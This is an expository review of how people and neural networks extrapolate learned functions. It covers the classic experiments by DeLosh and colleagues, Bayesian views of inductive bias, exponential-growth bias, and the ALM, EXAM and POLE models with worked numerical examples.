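# How people and neural networks extrapolate learned functions

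## What a function-learning experiment measures

Function learning means learning from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another, such as how a car's stopping distance depends on its speed. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. An experimenter picks a formula, shows a participant some input-output pairs from it, and then asks for the outputs at new inputs. More recently, researchers have given the same problems to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights until their outputs match the examples. In most of these experiments, the pairs alone do not determine the correct outputs, so the answers show the learner's assumptions about the function.

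### Two ways of showing the examples

In a sequential task, the examples come one at a time. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a now-classic version in which students learned how the amount of an unknown "Substance X" affects a person's arousal. Each training trial began with three empty horizontal bars on a screen. The computer filled the top bar to show the dose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student used the arrow keys to fill the second bar to the expected level of arousal, on a scale from 0 to 250, and pressed the space bar. The third bar then showed the correct level, together with the size of the error. The 200 training trials all used doses between 30 and 70. The 45 test trials that followed had no third bar or other feedback, and used 15 new doses inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

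A student in this experiment sees each pair only until the next trial starts and never sees a curve. The test answers therefore have to come from memory, either of the pairs themselves or of some summary of them. The student also has to judge lengths by eye and reproduce them.

A graph task shows all the examples at once. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed people clouds of 100 to 200 dots with parts of the picture left empty. Participants placed their own dots from left to right, a program joined these with a smooth curve, and participants could remove a dot if they disliked the result. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues reuse a simpler extrapolation task in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025). The scatter plot fills only the central 40 percent of the frame, and participants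 must extend the line into the white space.

In this format, memory hardly matters. The learner needs to spot the pattern and judge how much of the scatter is noise. The two formats can give different results for the same function, and *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* (Villagrá, Preda and Lucas, 2018) attributes much of the difference to whether the examples stay in view.

### Why a prediction outside the range reveals an assumption

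Interpolation is predicting the output for a new input that lies between the training inputs, and extrapolation is predicting it for one outside their range. People are good at interpolation. At the end of training, DeLosh and colleagues' students missed the correct level by an average of 2.4 units on a scale of 250, and by 3.2 on new doses inside the range. They made larger errors outside the range and differed more from one another.

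An example shows why the two tests are so unequal. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) ask what comes after 9, 15, 21. Most people would say 27. If these numbers are the outputs for inputs 1, 2 and 3, the straight line 6*x* + 3 passes through all three points. So does the sine wave 15 + 6 sin(π(*x* − 2)/2), which oscillates between 9 and 21 forever. A step function also fits if it is 9 up to input 1.5, 15 from there to 2.5, and 21 after that.

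| Input | Straight line | Sine wave | Step function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2.25 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 15 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 33 | 9 | 21 |
| 10 | 63 | 15 | 21 |

The three functions differ at nearly every input outside the three examples, though the wave occasionally meets a step again. Between the examples the gaps are small, and at input 2.25 a little noise or an imprecise response would hide them. At input 4 the three answers are too far apart to confuse. A learner who answers 27 there has favored the line, and that preference cannot have come from the examples, since all three functions fit them perfectly.

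A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the examples. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this bias from the learner's support, the set of functions it can consider at all. For example, a sine wave is outside the support of someone who has never encountered one, while someone who knows about waves and still answers 27 has a bias towards lines.

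One can write an inductive bias as a probability for every function, fixed before the learner sees any example. In that form it is a prior over functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a function *f* after the examples:

P(*f* | examples) ∝ P(examples | *f*) × P(*f*)

If two functions both pass exactly through every point, P(examples | *f*) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. In one of their models, Villagrá and colleagues gave rising lines a weight of 8 and periodic functions a weight of 0.01, to reflect what earlier experiments had found about people. A learner who considered only the line and the wave from the table, with those weights, would still favor the line by 800 to 1 after seeing 9, 15 and 21. The weighted average of the two predictions for input 4 would be just under 27. Real models spread the prior over infinitely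 many functions, often with a Gaussian process, which treats the outputs at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) is based on Gaussian processes.

A network fitted to the three points has no more evidence about inputs outside their range than a person does. It computes an output for input 4, or for input 4,000, with the same arithmetic it uses for input 2, and usually nothing in the output shows that the examples left the answer open. Its user may well assume that it has continued the examples as a person would. Good answers inside the range are weak evidence for this, because a network can produce them using a different method. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) give the example of an image classifier that "recognizes" cows by the green background they usually stand on. Every network has some inductive bias, and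 Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2022), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, built a tool that searches for the functions a given circuit generalizes most easily. A network's bias may or may not resemble a person's. As late as 2023, Segert and Cohen, in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, called it unclear whether the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was enough to reproduce the way people extrapolate.

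### Three standards for a good extrapolation

Suppose an instrument gives the readings 9, 15 and 21, and the sine wave really did produce them, so the next reading will be 15. A user who gives these readings to a network takes them for the start of a steady climb, which would continue to 27. Half of a group of volunteers also predict 27, while the other half think the climb is over and predict 21, so their average prediction is 24. If the network predicts 27, its error is 12 against the truth, 3 against the volunteers' average and 0 against what the user meant.

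The true generating function is the easiest standard to apply, because the experimenter knows it, but it can be unfair. Nothing in the three readings favours the wave, so a learner with sensible expectations will miss it. Wilson and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to rank seven unlabelled curves through the same five points. The curve that had generated the points took between 15 and 18 percent of first places, while a smooth statistical fit to them took 37 percent. A network that produced the true curve would therefore have matched the first choice of fewer than one in five of these people.

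The average continuation that people produce avoids this problem, but it reflects their errors as well as their expectations. After training on a straight line, the students in DeLosh and colleagues' experiment gave answers that were on average too low at both ends. By this standard, a network that extended the line exactly would count as less humanlike than one that reproduced the students' underestimates, which few users would want.

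The intended generalization is the continuation that the person who supplied the examples would accept as what they meant. Someone who types 9, 15, 21 into a spreadsheet and uses autofill to continue the column wants 27, and would reject 26.2 even if that were the average of a hundred hurried guesses.

People seem to recognize continuations that they fail to produce. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, had 511 people type predictions for bacteria cultures that shrank faster and faster. Many typed numbers that extended the last two examples in a straight line. Of that group, 61 percent still picked the correct curved shape when choosing among pictures, as did 46 percent of those whose typed predictions ran flat. Guessing would give 33 percent. The pictures included the stretch that participants had trained on, so some of them may have checked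 remembered points against the graphs. Said and Fischer acknowledge this but reply that people who saw the pictures before extrapolating did not extrapolate significantly better. A larger concern here is that the participants had not supplied the examples themselves, so picking out the experimenter's shape is probably an imperfect substitute for saying what one meant.

### What the usual measures leave out

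The most common measure is mean error, the average absolute or squared distance between each prediction and the correct value. These distances lose the direction of the error, so DeLosh and colleagues used signed errors for their test trials to see over- and underestimation. A single average also gives little information about shape, and it can depend mostly on the choice of scale. Said and Fischer divided each error by the correct value. By that measure, people did about thirty times worse on the steepest of three bacterial cultures than on the shallowest (8.86 against 0.30), although the share who recognized the correct shape fell by only about 15 percent. Much of the thirtyfold gap seems to come from dividing by a smaller number, since at the last time point the steepest culture is down to 34 bacteria and the shallowest still has 765. Someone who extends the last two examples in a straight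 line for both cultures is off by about fifteen times the correct value in the steep case and about 0.3 times the correct value in the shallow one.

One can compare a network with people by measuring its error against their responses instead of the true function. Jagadish and colleagues compute the mean squared difference between a network's predictions and the curves that participants drew for the same scatter plots. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ from one another. If two participants typically differ from each other as much as the network differs from either, the network may already be about as close to people as it can get.

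Comparing a network with individual people can give a very different result from comparing it with their average. If two people both continue a wave, but half a period out of step, their average is a flat line. A network that goes flat outside its training range would match that average but resemble neither person. People in real experiments also extrapolate differently from one another. Of the 36 students who trained on an arch-shaped curve in DeLosh and colleagues' first experiment, 29 continued the arch downwards at both ends, five did so only at the low end, and two did so at neither end and repeated outputs they had already learned. The group average was too high at the ends, but averaging did not cause this, because the overestimate remained when the experimenters excluded the seven who had not continued the arch at both ends.

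Averaging responses can also make people appear to know something that no individual knows. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish describe a study of everyday predictions in which people's pooled guesses matched those of an ideal reasoner with the correct prior, although each participant guessed only once about each quantity. In 2008, Mozer and colleagues got the same match from a model in which each person remembers at most a few relevant cases, so the match doesn't show that any individual knew the prior.

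Some models give a probability for every possible response, where others give a single prediction. For these, researchers can ask how likely the actual responses are under the model. With *W* responses **y**⁽¹⁾, …, **y**⁽ᵂ⁾ to the same examples, Wilson and colleagues use the product

∏ⱼ p(**y**⁽ʲ⁾ | examples, *k*)

where *k* is the kernel, the part of a Gaussian process that says how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. They then look for the kernel that makes the product largest. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, put the predictions of language models through a likelihood analysis in the same spirit.

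Unlike a plain distance, likelihood takes account of a model's confidence. For the earlier volunteers who split between 21 and 27, a model that predicts 27 with a standard deviation of 0.5 places every answer of 21 twelve standard deviations out, and one such answer makes the product tiny. A model that predicts 24 with a standard deviation of 3 does far better, even though nobody gave its most probable answer. Likelihood also compares only the candidate models. Villagrá and colleagues sorted people's extrapolations by which of two models made them more likely, one with all 40 training points and one with just the last five. Many participants who had to continue a wave from memory drew irregular, up-and-down curves. The five-point model predicted rising lines, so the procedure assigned many of these people to the 40-point model, even though they did not have all the points available.

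In a forced-choice task, participants pick from several continuations prepared by the experimenter instead of drawing their own. This removes errors in drawing and memory, and comes closest to measuring what people would accept. In Schulz and colleagues' version, 52 people saw a blue line with three possible continuations in red, each from a different kernel, and 69 percent of their choices went to the kernel built up from simple parts such as lines and waves. That kernel still received 68 percent of choices when the only alternative was a kernel from the family that had generated the curves. Both figures depend on which continuations were offered. A continuation that no participant would have drawn can win if the others are worse, and nobody can answer "none of these". Wilson and colleagues partly addressed this by asking their 50 judges afterwards about the curve they had ranked first.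 Forty-three said that it was likely to have generated the data and looked very similar to what they would have imagined; the other seven did not endorse their top choice in this way.

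## Rules or remembered examples (1963 to 1996)

A rule model assumes that a student who completes 200 trials with "Substance X" estimates an explicit formula, such as a line or a polynomial, that turns doses into levels of arousal. An exemplar model assumes that the student stores each dose with its level of arousal and predicts the level for a new dose from its similarity to the stored ones. J. Douglas Carroll posed the choice between these accounts in 1963, and it was still open in the mid-1990s.

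### Carroll's experiment and the two extreme views

Carroll (1963), in *Functional Learning*, assumed that people start such a task with a general form of function already available, and learn by setting its adjustable numbers. To test this, he had some people learn input-output pairs from a straight line or a quadratic curve, and others learn random pairs. According to Lucas and colleagues, people learned the line and the curve better than the random pairs, and they extrapolated appropriately.

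The advantage over random pairs is evidence against the idea that people memorize every pair separately, because a jumbled list should then be no harder to learn than an orderly one. It is weaker evidence against exemplar models in general. Similar inputs to a smooth function have similar outputs, so a learner who confuses two neighboring examples still gives nearly the right answer.

Extrapolation separates rule learners from exemplar learners more sharply than tests inside the trained range, where the two nearly agree if the examples are closely spaced. DeLosh and colleagues later used an arch-shaped curve that illustrates the difference. Its formula was *y* = 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12, and over the trained inputs, 30 to 70, the outputs lie between about 177 and 210. Carroll's extreme exemplar learner copies the output of the most similar stored input, so for an input of 90 it gives the output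 stored for 70, about 177. A learner who has worked out the formula answers about 77, far below any output in the training set.

### Two rule models

Carroll's model builds the learner's formula as a weighted sum of simpler functions:

*y* = *b*₀*f*₀(*x*) + *b*₁*f*₁(*x*) + … + *b*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*)

The learner has to find the weights *b*. Most later work used powers of *x* for the simpler functions, which makes the sum a polynomial:

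*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*x*² + … + *b*ₚ*x*ᵖ

In 1974 Brehmer added that people try a straight line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic. On the arch above, the best line through the training range is flat at about 199 and misses by as much as 22 units. Adjusting the slope cannot remove these errors, so the learner eventually adds a squared term, and the quadratic fits exactly.

Brehmer never specified how large an error makes a learner reject a linear function, or how the learner picks the weights to try. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of the approach. Without these details, the model can predict which functions should take longer to learn, but not how many trials they should take.

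Koh and Meyer developed their rule model from experiments on timed movements. In *Induction of Continuous Stimulus-Response Relations* (1989), they showed six students two vertical bars a certain distance apart. The students pressed a key twice, and a hidden function of the distance determined the correct time between presses. Two beeps then marked out the correct duration. The students received this feedback on eight of twelve distances, which ranged from 2.5 to 75 mm. The other four, from the middle of the range, tested interpolation.

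The hidden function in the first experiment was a power function, roughly *D* = 257 *L*^0.33, so doubling the distance lengthened the correct duration by about a quarter. Students' answers were close to it within the first session, and they were as accurate on the four distances without feedback as on the other eight. Students could not have done this by copying the answer for the nearest practiced distance. The correct duration for 13.1 mm was 601 milliseconds, but for the nearest practiced distance, 8.0 mm, it was 512. But a learner who blends several remembered answers could do much better, so the result mainly excludes the simplest kind of exemplar model.

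The next two experiments used a logarithmic function and a straight line that did not pass through zero. Early on, students' responses in both were biased towards a power function. With the logarithmic function, the durations they produced were too short for middle distances and too long at both ends. The line produced the opposite pattern. These errors shrank over five sessions.

Koh and Meyer explained this with a model they called adaptive regression, which they published in full in 1991. The learner fits a polynomial to the logarithms of the inputs and outputs:

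ln *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *x* + *b*₂ (ln *x*)² + … + *b*ₚ (ln *x*)ᵖ

and chooses the weights that minimize

λ × (sum of squared errors) + (1 − λ) × (curvature of the fitted function)

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. On logarithmic axes, every power function is a straight line with no curvature. After a few trials the curvature term dominates and the learner answers with a power function. As examples accumulate, the squared errors come to dominate and the fit can bend. The logarithms have an independent motive too. When people adjust a sensation of one kind, such as loudness, to match another, such as brightness, the matches usually follow power functions.

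*Multivariable Function Learning* extended the model to two inputs. Participants predicted how long a ball takes to roll down a slope, given the slope's length and angle. They handled length well almost immediately but made systematic errors with angle, which disappeared only with practice. This fits the model, because rolling time is a power function of length (it grows with the square root) but not exactly a power function of the angle in degrees.

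### Which functions are hard to learn

By the 1990s there were enough experiments to rank functions by how quickly people learn them. Busemeyer and colleagues put increasing lines first, followed by increasing curves, decreasing functions, functions that change direction, and finally periodic functions. The steps rest on very different amounts of evidence:

- **Increasing before decreasing.** Naylor and Clark found this in 1968, and Brehmer found it repeatedly in the early 1970s. The comparisons used straight lines, so its extension to curves is partly a guess.
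- **Lines before increasing curves.** This comes from Byun's 1995 experiments and those of DeLosh and colleagues. It depends on how one measures the quantities, since Koh and Meyer's students found a power function easier than a line.
- **One direction before a change of direction.** Nine studies support this step, from Carroll's in 1963 to two in 1995.
- **Periodic functions last.** Only one experiment, by Byun, had made the comparison, but the difference was large. In the figures that Lucas and colleagues collected, the average error was 0.18 for a line, 0.28 for a quadratic and 0.68 for a periodic function.

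The same figures suggest the ranking is only approximate. In another of Byun's experiments, an S-shaped curve that never changes direction produced 2.6 times the error of a line (0.39 against 0.15), while the quadratic above produced only about 1.6 times the error of the line it was compared with.

Brehmer's sequence of hypotheses explains why people learn lines before curves. It also fits two studies, by Summers and colleagues in 1969 and Sawyer in 1991, in which people learning a curve at first gave answers that looked most like a line. It does not explain why increasing lines are easier to learn than decreasing ones, since both are polynomials of the same degree, unless we also assume that people initially expect a positive slope. The sequence also ends with cubics, too early to explain how people learn periodic functions. A cubic can change direction at most twice, but people eventually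 learn waves with two full peaks, which change direction at least three times.

Another problem comes from DeLosh and colleagues, who trained students on a line, an arch, and a rising curve that levels off. A polynomial needs only the first power to fit the line closely and the second to fit the arch, but it needs the third to fit the rising curve. A learner who works up through the powers should therefore master the arch before the rising curve, but early in training the students did better on the rising curve.

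Adaptive regression does better here. A power function has a constant slope on logarithmic axes, so the change in a function's slope on those axes between the lower and upper halves of the training range measures how far it departs from a power function. The table lists this change for the three functions and for a mirror image of the line.

| Function, for inputs 30 to 70 | Change in slope on logarithmic axes |
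|---|---|
| Increasing line, 30 + 2.2*x* | 0.07 |
| Rising curve, 200(1 − e^(−*x*/25)) | 0.17 |
| Decreasing line, 250 − 2.2*x* | 0.59 |
| Arch, 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12 | 0.85 |

People learn them in this order, and the model produces the same order without a separate preference for positive slopes. But the numbers depend on the constants in each formula, and a line with a much larger intercept would bend more.

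### Exponential growth

The best-known early finding about extrapolation came from outside this debate. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years and asked them to predict its value in a later year. In one version the index grew as e^*x*, with 1970 as year 1, so the values were about 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Continuing the exponential to 1979 gives about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct value.

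A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes these answers with a formula. If the true series multiplies by e^*b* at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by *α*e^(*βb*), with *α* at or slightly above 1 and *β* typically below 0.2. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, people would project the pollution index to grow by 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent. Starting from 148, their next five values would be 181, 221, 270, 329 and 402. These lie close to a straight line, and DeLosh and colleagues concluded from the 1975 experiments that people extrapolate almost linearly even when the function is exponential.

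Nearly every account of function learning predicts such large errors, so they reveal little about how people extrapolate. The next table applies several of these accounts to the same five numbers.

| How the learner continues the series | Prediction for 1979 |
|---|---|
| Copies the nearest stored value | 148 |
| Fits a line to all five values | 283 |
| Uses the reduced growth factor (*β* = 0.2) | 402 |
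| Fits a power function | about 490 |
| Extends the last two values in a line | 613 |
| Fits a quadratic | 955 |
| Fits a cubic | 2,258 |
| Continues the exponential | about 22,000 |

All but the last are well below half the correct value. The participants' answers did keep rising, which rules out pure copying, but a low answer alone is little evidence of which other method produced it. Researchers also disagreed about the shape of the curve that people's answers followed. A study by Keren had described it as a weakened exponential. Jones (1984) reanalyzed that study in *Perception of inflation* and argued that a polynomial fitted the answers better.

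The error became known as exponential-growth bias, and later experiments tested whether it depends on showing people numbers. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people grossly underestimated growth with graphs as well as number series. The underestimation was much smaller in both formats when the series decreased, and about a quarter of participants extrapolated decreasing numbers correctly.

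Graph studies multiplied again during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate scatter plots. The participants continued linear trends precisely and with little bias, so people who can see the data don't simply avoid large answers. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. Their predictions were far too low when the vertical axis was linear, especially when the epidemic was already advanced, but some predictions from logarithmic axes were close to correct.

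A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, so we would expect this improvement from people who extend lines well. But the axis also causes errors. Participants in *Is my visualization better than yours?* underestimated growth on a linear axis and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. They also misread the small tick marks on the logarithmic axis as marking evenly spaced values.

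The wording of a question can matter as much as the axis. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* described an outbreak that would reach about a million cases in 30 days. When people were told the daily growth rate and asked to estimate the number of cases, their median answer was 15,000. When they were told the doubling time instead, it was 256,000. When they were asked how long the outbreak would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was exactly right under both descriptions.

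The bias has therefore held up for growing series on ordinary axes, but it is not a fixed limit on what people can extrapolate.

### Too few tests outside the range

Most of the experiments on difficulty measured how fast people learned the training pairs, and Koh and Meyer tested new inputs only inside the trained range. DeLosh and colleagues found three function-learning studies that had tested inputs outside it. Carroll's was an unpublished technical report, Surber's (1987) was described briefly in a chapter on another topic, and Wagenaar and Sagaria's covered one type of function and a small range of new inputs.

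In all three, people extrapolated in the direction of the function they had learned, so they were not only copying stored answers. By then, however, psychologists had built more flexible exemplar models. In these associative networks, a new input partly activates many stored examples, and each example partly activates a range of responses, so the network's answer can move somewhat beyond the trained outputs. Psychologists could not tell whether the networks could extrapolate as far as people do, because nobody had measured how far people extrapolate on several kinds of function under the same conditions.

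## The extrapolation test and the models it favoured (1997 to 2006)

DeLosh and colleagues measured how far people extrapolate on several kinds of function under the same conditions. They trained 108 students at Purdue University and tested them across the whole scale of doses. Of four models fitted only to the training trials, a new one best predicted the test answers. It stores examples and extrapolates from them in straight lines when it responds.

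### Three functions and three training sets

Each student learned the increasing line, the rising curve or the arch from the previous section. Students saw either 8 different doses 25 times each, 20 doses 10 times each, or 50 doses 4 times each. The doses were always spread about evenly between 30 and 70. There were nine groups of 12 students, one for each combination of function and set of doses.

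Students with eight doses neither learned faster nor extrapolated less than students with more. If they had been memorizing the pairs, they should have learned faster, because people memorize short lists faster than long ones. They might also have extrapolated less, because eight pairs are few enough to remember individually, while 50 encourage a learner to look for a summary. The number of doses made a difference only among the six most accurate learners in each condition. For those who learned the line, the average training error rose from 1.9 with eight doses to 5.2 with 50.

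DeLosh and colleagues suggest that two influences cancelled out: students with few doses saw each one more often, while students with many doses saw ones close enough together to reinforce each other. With 12 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* points to later experiments in which people seemed to learn simple associations from sparse examples and a general function from dense ones, so the null result may not hold for other tasks.

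Outside the trained range, the students' average answers went far beyond the outputs they had learned and in the right direction, but their errors depended on the function. At both ends of the scale, students underestimated the line and overestimated the rising curve and the arch.

The errors on the two curves are what we would expect from someone who extends functions in a straight line. Both curves bend downwards, so a straight continuation from either edge of the training range lies above them. Straight-line extension cannot explain the errors on the line, since it would give the correct answers there. The errors also don't fit a learner who has found the formula, because a formula that works at 70 works equally well at 90.

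A second experiment checked whether the instructions or the story about arousal had produced these results. Its 24 participants learned how the amount of a plant hormone affects a plant's height. The function was the same arch, raised by 20 units. The instructions told participants only to learn each pair and did not hint that the pairs were related. After just 60 training trials, they extrapolated almost exactly as the first group had.

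### A network that stays close to its examples

The exemplar account in this comparison was the associative-learning model (ALM), a small neural network adapted from a successful model of how people learn categories. It has an input node for every possible dose and an output node for every possible level of arousal. A dose *x* activates each input node *Xᵢ* according to how similar the two are:

aᵢ(*x*) = exp(−γ(*x* − *Xᵢ*)²)

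A large γ makes similarity fall off quickly with distance. Weights *w*ⱼᵢ then carry the activation to the output nodes:

oⱼ(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ aᵢ(*x*)

The probability of the answer *Y*ⱼ is that node's share of the total output activation, so the model's average answer is

m(*x*) = Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ oⱼ(*x*) / Σₖ oₖ(*x*)

On a training trial, the correct level *z* also activates the output nodes, most strongly those closest to it: fⱼ(*z*) = exp(−γ(*z* − *Y*ⱼ)²). Each weight then changes by

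Δ*w*ⱼᵢ = α [fⱼ(*z*) − oⱼ(*x*)] aᵢ(*x*)

where α is the learning rate. Because a dose of 50 also activates the nodes for 49 and 51, training on one dose changes the answers for its neighbors.

This generalization lets ALM learn orderly pairs faster than random ones, an advantage that Carroll had thought no associative model could explain. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues trained ALM on Carroll's materials. Its average error was 0.03 for the line and 0.21 for a scrambled version of the same pairs. People's errors were 0.03 and 0.94, so the model also did better on the orderly pairs, but by much less. Its gap was smaller partly because the modelers averaged its answers before measuring their error. When they made similarity too narrow, the advantage of orderly pairs disappeared, as Carroll had expected.

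Outside the training range, ALM does much worse. At a dose of 90, the most active trained nodes are those near 70, and their weights produce outputs close to the ones learned there. These nodes are only weakly active, but ALM divides by the total activation, so the weak activation does not shrink the prediction. The prediction for the arch therefore stays near 177. DeLosh and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.003 to 3, and none produced substantial extrapolation.

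ALM's starting weights also affect its predictions far from the training examples. Busemeyer and colleagues gave the network starting weights that produced *y* = *x*, to represent people's expectation that more of one thing goes with more of another. Training on the middle of the scale hardly changed the weights for very small and very large inputs, so the predictions there returned towards *y* = *x*. This is an early example of a network's default extrapolation, meaning what it predicts outside its training range when nothing is done to control it. Here the default came mainly from the starting weights the modelers chose, rather than from the examples.

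### Adding a straight line

The extrapolation-association model (EXAM) learns in the same way as ALM, but has nodes only for the doses and outputs that appeared in training. The important difference is in how it answers. It first matches the new dose to one of the stored doses, with probability aᵢ(*x*)/Σₖ aₖ(*x*). It then retrieves the outputs for that dose and for the stored doses on either side, and uses them to draw a line:

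*y* = m(*Xᵢ*) + [m(*Xᵢ*₊₁) − m(*Xᵢ*₋₁)] / [*Xᵢ*₊₁ − *Xᵢ*₋₁] × (*x* − *Xᵢ*)

The first term is the remembered output, and the second adds the local slope times the distance from the remembered dose. At the edge of the training range, the remembered dose has no neighbor on one side, so EXAM uses the remembered dose in its place. EXAM calculates a slope from stored pairs only when it needs one, and never estimates a formula for the whole function.

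DeLosh and colleagues compared EXAM with three other models: ALM, Carroll and Brehmer's polynomial model, and Koh and Meyer's adaptive regression. They set each model's parameters using the last 50 training trials, then used the models to predict the test answers without further adjustment. All four models could fit the training data, so only their predictions outside the training range distinguished them.

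The polynomial model reproduced the line and the arch exactly in the outer regions, where students made large errors. Adaptive regression made errors, but some were in the opposite direction to the students'. It was too high at the upper end of the line and too low at the lower end of the arch. EXAM erred in the same direction as the students for all three functions, although it fitted their responses less well at the lower end of the line.

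EXAM's success on the two curves is robust, because any straight extension from the edge gives errors in that direction. Its success on the line is less robust. The model's outputs start near zero and rise towards the correct values during training. Doses at the edges of the range have neighbors on only one side, so their outputs rise more slowly and remain a little low. A low output at 70 makes the last step of the line too flat, so its continuation above 70 falls short. A low output at 30 makes the first step too steep, so its continuation below 30 drops too far.

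This explanation holds only if training ends before the model has learned the edges as well as the rest. The fitting procedure made this more likely by selecting the smallest learning rate that fitted the training data well enough. When DeLosh and colleagues used the same settings for all three functions, with α at 0.9 and γ at 3, EXAM extended the line correctly, without the underestimate.

### The arch at a dose of 90

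The arch shows how much these accounts' predictions differ. At a dose of 90, its formula, 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12, gives about 77, while copying the output stored for 70 gives about 177. At 70 the arch is falling by about 3.33 units per unit of dose, so continuing in a straight line from there to 90 gives 110.

EXAM's prediction depends slightly on the training set, because it computes the slope from the two highest stored doses. With eight training doses, the two highest are 64 and 69.5, with outputs of 193.7 and 178.3. The slope between them is −2.79, which gives a prediction of 121 at a dose of 90. With 50 training doses, the two highest are 69.5 and 70, the slope is −3.29, and the prediction is 111. These figures assume that the learner remembers the exact outputs, but the students saw them rounded to whole numbers.

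DeLosh and colleagues give the students' averages as numbers only for the lowest and highest test doses, 1 and 99. The table uses the 29 students who extrapolated at both ends.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 90 | Dose 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | 10 | 77 | 10 |
| Copying the nearest trained output | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| Straight continuation from the edge | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| EXAM, 8 training doses | 96 | 121 | 96 |
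| EXAM, 50 training doses | 81 | 111 | 81 |
| Average of 29 students | 63 | not given | 81 |

At the upper end, the students' average lay almost exactly on the straight continuation. If their average answer fell steadily from 177 at the edge to 81 at the end, it was about 111 at a dose of 90. A network should output 77 there if we judge it by the formula, but about 111 if we judge it by these students.

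At the lower end, the students' answers were 17 units below the straight line but still 53 units above the formula. EXAM cannot produce this difference between the two ends, because the arch and the training doses are symmetrical.

A good match to the average does not show that individual students extended a straight line. If half had followed the arch down to 10 and the other half stopped at 150, their average would also have been 80. DeLosh and colleagues plotted two students who stayed very close to the arch throughout, so at least some did not extend a line.

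These students' answers are hard to explain with EXAM. To account for individual differences, DeLosh and colleagues proposed that people apply the linear step on only some trials. At a dose of 99, a student who never applied it would answer 177, and one who always did would answer between 81 and 96. No mixture of the two gives an answer as low as 10. A straight line from the edge of the training range to 10 would need a slope of −5.75, which is steeper than the arch ever falls within that range. Students who followed the arch must have noticed that its slope was changing, which is closer to what a rule model assumes.

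The five students who continued the arch only at the lower end may have expected a positive slope throughout. DeLosh and colleagues note that EXAM would make the same error if it stored slopes during training, started with a bias toward positive slopes and revised that bias slowly.

### One function or several lines

EXAM models a learner with one consistent set of memories. In 2002, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang reported that people who learn a complicated function may instead divide it into pieces. Their participants used wind speed to predict how fast a fire would spread. Each fire was labelled with a type, which had no effect on the correct answer but tended to go with one part of the curve. Many participants later gave different predictions for the same wind speed when the label changed. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning, in which a person holds separate parcels of knowledge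 that can contradict each other.

Suppose that someone learns the arch from the last section with a red label on doses from 30 to 50 and a blue label on doses from 50 to 70. They could simply remember that red means rising and blue means falling. Straight lines through the ends of each half have slopes of 1.67 for red and −1.67 for blue. At a dose of 60, the red line gives 227 and the blue line gives 193, while the correct answer is 202 for both. At a dose of 90, the red line gives 277, which is off the students' scale, and the blue line gives 143. Within the training range, this person would seem to know the arch fairly well.

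Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke built a model around this idea in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). The model, POLE, contains many "experts", each a fixed straight line. It learns which line works best for which inputs, and it can use a label as well as the size of the input. For a new input, it chooses one line and uses it to predict the output. It approximates a curve with a series of line segments, and it usually extrapolates along whichever line worked near the edge of the range.

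For simple functions, POLE and EXAM therefore often make similar predictions. They differ when two lines compete. If a person sometimes uses the rising line and sometimes the falling one, repeated answers to the same input should form two clusters with a gap between them. EXAM's predicted average could fall in that gap, where the person never answers, which is the same problem that arises from averaging across people. Kalish and colleagues reported experiments in which people's answers did form separate clusters.

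The evidence supports one of POLE's two claims better than the other. *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts* distinguishes the claim that people switch between several experts from the claim that the experts are always linear. Contradictory answers to the same input support the first claim but are much weaker evidence for the second, because someone could also switch between two curves. The students who followed the arch closely far outside the range, without a label to help them, are hard to reconcile with a model that picks one straight line and stays with it.

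### New tests of EXAM and the underestimated line

The 1997 comparison had been somewhat unfair to rule models, because the polynomial model came without a learning procedure and DeLosh and colleagues had borrowed one from engineering. In *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005) gave the rule models psychologically motivated learning mechanisms and compared them with associative models again. They tested the models on extrapolation, people's progress during training, and the order of difficulty of different functions. EXAM again did best overall, which made it harder to blame the failure of rule models on an arbitrary learning method.

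A year later, Kwantes and Neal re-examined linear functions, where EXAM's explanation had been weakest. In three experiments, people underestimated a rising line reliably only below the training range. EXAM attributes underestimates to incomplete learning, which predicts them both below and above the range. Neither EXAM nor POLE could account for the result as published, but small changes to either model were enough.

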